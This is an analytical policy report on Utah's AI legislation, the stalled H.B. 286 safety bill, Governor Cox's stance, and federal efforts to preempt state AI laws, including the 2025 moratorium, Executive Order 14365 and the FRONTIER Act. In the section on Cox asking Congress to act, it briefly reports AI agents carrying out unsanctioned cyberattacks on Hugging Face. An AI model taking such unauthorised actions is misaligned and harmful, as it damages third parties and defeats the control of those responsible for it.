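If a teenager in Utah had had the conversations that the Raine family describes, H.B. 438 probably would not have applied, because OpenAI does not present ChatGPT mainly as a companion. H.B. 286 would have applied, but it would not have directly prohibited the conversations. The state could have penalized the developer for having no plan, ignoring its plan or hiding the incident. If the company had followed a weak plan, the state would have had little to punish, though the public could have read the plan and criticized it.

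### How the bill stalled

A House committee approved H.B. 286 on January 27 by eight votes to none, with two members absent, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). On February 5, Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which sets it aside without a vote but leaves it on the calendar. The House never took it up again, returning it to the Rules Committee on March 3 and filing it as dead on March 6, according to the action log on PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

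The bill never passed the House, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says it died in the Senate. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* originally said the bill had passed, but KSL corrected the error.

On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Cullimore a memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to H.B. 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." The memo was one page long and gave no legal justification, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. UPR also reports that the memo came a few days before the House set the bill aside, but according to the action log, it came a week after. The memo may well explain why House leaders never revived the bill, but it can't explain why they first set it aside unless the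 administration had already objected in private.

### What Cox said in Washington

On February 19, a week after the memo, Cox spoke at Politico's governors' summit in Washington. He said "regulation should be left to the states" and warned about companies that sell sexualized chatbots to children. Route Fifty also quotes him calling it "common sense" to use AI for humankind's benefit while regulating it so that companies "don't destroy humankind."

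Neither KUER nor Route Fifty quotes Cox endorsing H.B. 286. He defended the state's right to pass such a law, but his example fit H.B. 438 better, since H.B. 286 mostly covered safety plans and reporting. ParentsRISE!, a group that includes parents who have lost children to online harms, had written to him and to legislative leaders asking them to move H.B. 286 forward. The legislature never sent him the bill, so he did not have to decide whether to sign it over the White House's objections.

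Cox later came to support two central parts of Fiefia's bill at the federal level. In September, he called for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, according to Gehrke (2026) in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*.

### The arguments over H.B. 286

Cullimore based his objection on the distinction between development and use. He told the Deseret News in January that Utah had always taken a "super light touch" on development, and he worried that the bill would influence how companies built future models. Other Republican leaders feared that companies would move abroad for looser laws.

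Fiefia replied that the bill left development and algorithms alone. According to Utah News Dispatch, he told the House committee that companies would only have to explain how they would protect children and the public, and report any incidents. He was right that the bill did not regulate how companies train models. But developers would also have had to explain how they protected unreleased models from theft, and report to the state every three months on catastrophic risks from models they were using internally, even if no customer in Utah ever used those models. The child protection plan is easy to describe as regulation of use, but it is hard to say the same of these requirements.

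The national security objection was vaguer. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised such concerns, but he did not explain them when asked. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's worry about states using laws to tell the federal government what to do on national security. The bill's text gives little support for that worry, because it excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let developers redact anything that would endanger national security. A more specific worry would be that a small state office would hold sensitive reports about the most advanced models, and foreign spies would want to read them.

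Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, accused the White House of inconsistency. He said David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had pushed to loosen controls on selling Nvidia's chips to China, which Toscano considered a far greater security risk than Fiefia's bill. The criticism of Sacks is fair, but it doesn't show the bill was harmless.

Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, objected to both of Fiefia's bills. He argued that companies already improve their products in response to the market, that the bills blamed AI for deeper mental health problems among young people, and that lawmakers were relying on "a handful of unrepresentative users." One death can't show how common a harm is, but incident reports under H.B. 286 would have helped measure it. KSL described Frazier and Cullimore as among the state's top AI policy experts,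 but neither works for the Office of AI Policy. Fiefia said his chatbot bill was based on that office's recommendations.

The public seemed to favor H.B. 286. More than 90% of Utah voters supported each of its components in a January poll, but two groups that campaign for AI safety laws, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, had commissioned it. Although the White House called the bill "unfixable" in its memo, Fiefia said he saw the memo as the start of a "future partnership" with the administration. Despite the White House's opposition to the bill, he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary in June with 69.5% of the vote, and he will join the Senate in 2027.

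### Would the Supreme Court back Cox?

Cox's prediction is strongest if "sexualized chatbot" means one that produces explicit material for minors. The Supreme Court held in *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) that a state may forbid the sale of sexual material to minors even if adults have a right to buy it. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, a less strict test than the one Utah's social media act failed, because the Texas law kept children from material they had no right to see and burdened adults only incidentally. Utah could rely on both decisions to defend a law against explicit chatbots for minors.

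The prediction is weaker for a chatbot that flirts with a fifteen-year-old, says it loves her and begs her not to log off. Much of that speech would not meet the legal definition of sexual material harmful to minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children. A company could cite that decision to challenge a ban on romantic role-play.

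Appeals courts have recently become more favorable to states. In June 2026, a divided Sixth Circuit panel revived an Ohio law that requires parental consent before children under 16 open social media accounts, according to Law360's *Split 6th Circ. Revives Ohio's Social Media Age Limit Law*. Masnick faults that ruling for accepting a "moral panic" and sees it as part of the spread of age checks beyond pornography since *Paxton*. In October, the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to a similar Georgia law, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). Neither ruling binds the Tenth Circuit, which covers Utah. In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a social media law during an appeal, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional.

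Unlike social media, chatbots also raise the question of whether a machine's output counts as speech at all. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that the output of Character.AI's companion chatbot was protected speech. If higher courts agree, states will have much more freedom to regulate chatbots. If they don't, even H.B. 438's reminders could be challenged, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies deliver its messages. NetChoice is using that argument against Minnesota's mental health warnings on social media, according to Law360's *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*. A reminder that a chatbot is not human is easier to defend than a contested health warning because it is plainly true.

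Cox is therefore probably right about explicit chatbots, but his position is much less secure on emotional manipulation, the harm he describes when he says that AI can imitate a relationship. Even if a Utah law survived a free speech challenge, federal law could still preempt it.

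## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Since May 2025, Republicans in Washington have tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws through a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order and a statement from a federal agency. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals, so Utah's AI laws still stand. Cox opposed a blanket ban on state AI laws, but he thinks the country needs some national rules, and in September 2026 he asked Congress to write them.

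### What Congress can do that a president can't

Under the Constitution's supremacy clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces. If it doesn't, a court may still find that a state law has to give way, for example because a company can't obey both laws. A moratorium, by contrast, suspends state authority for a limited time and does not require a federal standard in its place (Center for American Progress, 2025). A company selling companion chatbots could then face no specific state or federal rules.

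Congress can also set a minimum standard and let states go further, which is known as floor preemption. The Center for American Progress offers the Clean Air Act as a model. That law lets states set stricter limits for power plants and factories, but it generally stops every state except California from writing its own emission standards for new cars, because manufacturers sell the same car everywhere. The car rules are the closer analogy for AI, since developers also tend to offer the same model everywhere.

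A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. He can tell federal lawyers to sue a state, and he can withhold grants if Congress has given him that power. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a binding regulation, but only if Congress has given it the authority. A policy statement has less force because it only explains how the agency reads existing law. These rules limit what the Trump administration can do without Congress, though a state may still change its laws to avoid a lawsuit or keep its funding.

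### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025, the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a 10-year moratorium on state and local AI laws. Section 43201 covered laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision-making tools, according to the New York Law Journal. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that House Republicans exempted laws with criminal penalties so that states could still prosecute cases involving child sexual abuse material. That exemption would not have covered Utah's disclosure rules, which carry civil fines.

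Cox objected to the moratorium in a PBS broadcast that June. According to Deseret News, he said several House members had told his team they did not know about it when they voted for the bill. He hoped the final version would allow Utah's "smart type of regulation" but still stop "the bad kind". A court could not apply that distinction, and most governors would count their own state's laws as the smart type.

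The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but its Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senators therefore tied the moratorium to funding, so that states would have had to pause enforcement of their AI laws to qualify for a share of $500 million in AI infrastructure grants. They later cut the moratorium to five years. On July 1 they voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort in the Senate, voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen estimated the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving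 vehicles.

The Center for American Progress noted that preemption would probably need 60 votes in the Senate outside a budget bill. Supporters therefore chose a bill that Congress would feel obliged to pass, the annual defense authorization. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 19, Republicans were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws. In his summit speech on December 2, Cox promised to fight the federal government if it tried to stop Utah from protecting children. Republican leaders left preemption out of the defense bill that month.

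### Executive Order 14365 and the pressure on Colorado

Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, the federal broadband program. These funds are what a state has left after paying to build its networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the order and the federal actions that followed.

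The order's exception for child safety applies only to the law Trump asked his advisers to draft to preempt state AI laws. He told them not to propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety. The exception does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or limit the funding condition. Cox could cite it as a sign that the administration saw children as a proper subject for state law, but it gave Utah no legal protection. A week later, he backed a strong national framework in his National Review article.

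Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He is right, but the task force can ask a judge to strike a law down.

The White House published its recommendations for Congress on March 20, 2026, and asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress acts on them.

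Colorado shows how much pressure the administration could apply anyway. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department sued. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had doubts about the original act when he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it, so the lawsuits were not the only cause.

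On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement that used Colorado's act as its example, though Colorado had just replaced that act. The commission proposed to treat such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Its theory is that the law could force a company to alter accurate AI output to avoid discriminatory results, and that the altered output would deceive consumers, which federal law forbids. EPIC replied that the commission can't preempt state law, and a court would make the final decision. The theory would fit Utah's disclosure rule poorly, because telling customers they are talking to a machine makes deception less likely.

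Other states kept legislating. Six months after the order, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that governors had vetoed or derailed many of the sweeping bills, and that legislators had turned to narrower ones on chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and catastrophic risk.

### The argument for one national rule

A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so 50 legislatures can each set conditions on one product. Companies can handle some differences by following the stricter law everywhere. For example, if one state required a chatbot to remind children every hour that it is a machine, and another required a reminder every three hours, hourly reminders would satisfy both. But if one state required companies to keep proof of a user's age and another required them to delete it, no single version could comply with both. Even compatible laws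 cost money to follow, and a large developer can afford lawyers more easily than a start-up can. If companies adopt the strictest large state's rules nationwide, that state's legislators in effect set rules for people in Utah, who can't vote them out.

The argument for federal preemption is strongest for frontier models. A cyberattack carried out by an AI system would not be confined to one state, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and technical staff that no state office can match. Supporters also fear that slow or contradictory rules would help China catch up.

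A national AI rule can still be strong. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who led the vote to remove the 2025 moratorium, later proposed "one federal rulebook for AI". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a draft that would give developers a legal duty of care and set rules for companion chatbots used by children.

Cox granted part of this argument in June 2025, agreeing that "a hodgepodge" of state laws would cause the country to "fall behind and we would lose this global race". That was a large concession from a governor defending state laws, and probably too large. Many state AI laws concern disclosure, deepfakes or products for children, and these seem unlikely to decide a race to build the best models. Cox has made much the same point about chatbots sold to children.

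That June, Utah House leaders and 62 legislators sent the state's congressional delegation a letter written by Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican. Fiefia told Deseret News that states are "laboratories for innovation" in policy and can adapt faster than Washington. He said the AI race could be won with safety measures in place, and argued that a moratorium would punish responsible companies by letting their competitors behave unethically.

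Senator Kirk Cullimore signed the letter but objected to much less. He thought Congress wanted to stop "foundational regulations", which restrict the kind of technology companies can develop, and he was willing to accept federal conditions on those. He complained that the drafting was so broad that it might also cover Utah's consumer rules. Cox's position was closer to Cullimore's than to Fiefia's, since he also defended Utah's laws by saying they did not tell companies how to develop their models. Cullimore and Fiefia disagreed again the following winter, over H.B. 286.

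The states' best evidence against preemption is Congress's record of inaction. If Utah had waited for a national rule, it would have no law on mental health chatbots today. Contradictory state laws remain a problem, but Congress's inaction is a good reason not to suspend them before it has agreed on a replacement.

### Cox asks Congress to act

By September 2026, the debate had moved to the most advanced models. AI agents had carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX had called for a global slowdown in AI development. In a September 13 interview published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Cox said the federal government needed "a much bigger role than the role that they're actually playing". He also said he was embarrassed by Congress's response "to just about everything".

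The next day, he called on social media for a "consistent national framework for the development of frontier AI" and published an open letter on the subject. According to KSL, he asked Congress for four things:

- mandatory reporting of safety incidents;
- protection for employees who raise concerns;
- independent evaluations of the most advanced models;
- a block on selling China the components it needs.

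He also urged the leading AI companies to "ensure model capability does not outpace controllability". He ruled out "shutting things down" and admitted that government "doesn't get this right often either".

Trump took the opposite view the same day. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI was pleasing only China. Gehrke reported that Trump also called concerns about AI a "HOAX". House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that safety is mainly the companies' responsibility, while Senate Majority Leader John Thune was open to "light touch" regulation. Cox was not the only Republican governor at odds with Trump, as others had joined Democratic governors in asking for federal guardrails.

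In December 2025, Cox told technology executives that government should not instruct them in how to develop AI. Incident reports and whistleblower protection are consistent with that position, since neither requires a company to train a model in a particular way. Independent evaluation is harder to reconcile with it, because an evaluation with no consequences would be of little use, and one that could delay a release would shape what developers build.

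Cox has been fairly consistent in saying that the federal government should deal with AI development. He warned about a hodgepodge of state laws in June 2025 and endorsed a national framework that December. He now wants the federal government to do more by checking developers' work. The Hugging Face attacks, which he cited himself, are a reasonable explanation for the change. KSL does not quote him on whether the framework should override state laws on frontier models.

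### The FRONTIER Act

The leading House bill came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to join him. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers their first draft, from June. They introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

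The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large developers of frontier models to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. Organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess the very largest developers. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day. The bill would provide at least two of the things Cox asked for, incident reporting and independent evaluation, along with an emergency power much stronger than anything he requested.

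In return, section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. Savings clauses, which list the powers a law leaves alone, would let states keep:

- general laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules for the businesses and people who use AI, including consumer protection and privacy laws, if they impose no duties on how developers build, test or release models;
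- laws that protect minors from harm by AI, including rules on sexual content, self-harm and parental controls;
- rules for state agencies' own purchase and use of AI.

This is close to the division of labor Cox favors, in which the federal government handles the dangers of frontier development and states regulate how people, especially children, use AI. The word "new" could mean obligations that a state adds after the bill passes or any that go beyond the federal ones. Which meaning applies would decide whether existing state laws on frontier models survive. Section 9 has no end date, whereas the June draft would have preempted state laws for three years.

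On November 19, Trahan instead proposed floor preemption, under which the federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Advocacy groups had asked the Senate for this in a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signers included the Institute for Family Studies, which had defended H.B. 286.

The two versions would affect Utah's measures as follows. The rows on H.B. 286 show what would happen if Utah revived and passed the bill.

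| Utah measure | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule for businesses using AI | Survives | Survives |
| Mental health chatbot law | Survives | Survives |
| H.B. 286: safety plans, risk assessments and incident reports | Blocked | Survives only where stricter than federal law |
| H.B. 286: child protection plan | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| H.B. 286: whistleblower protection | Probably survives | Survives if at least as strong as federal law |

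The disclosure rule and the chatbot law are safe from preemption because they do not address catastrophic risk, though the 2025 House moratorium would probably have suspended both. H.B. 286's child protection plan imposes a duty on developers, but the savings clause for minors is broad enough to cover it. H.B. 286's whistleblower protection falls outside all three areas in section 9(b).

Even if the federal bill set only a minimum standard, much of the rest of H.B. 286 might not survive. Utah's bill applied its main duties to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The federal bill would cover a company with just over $50 million in revenue over three years if it had spent $1 billion on AI. It would also require a yearly independent audit, while H.B. 286 only required developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

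Utah's best case would be for requirements such as the 24-hour warning to police about an imminent danger. Separate reports to the Office of AI Policy would be harder to defend as "more protective", because the federal bill already lets state attorneys general sign up to receive certain reports. Broadband Breakfast lists as an open question who would decide whether a second report makes the public safer or only repeats the first.

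### Congress in December 2026

Congress still has not passed a law on frontier AI or preemption. In September, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but saw no quick path to a law (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*). CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats had asked Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed safeguards. Unless both chambers pass the FRONTIER Act first, it will expire with the current Congress in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

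They would do so in a different Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) says a federal standard could follow but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue. In October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate committee that handles technology, published six principles for governing AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Trahan's floor has a better chance under Democratic leaders, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto any that pass. Until Congress acts, Utah can keep enforcing its disclosure and mental health chatbot laws unless a court stops it.
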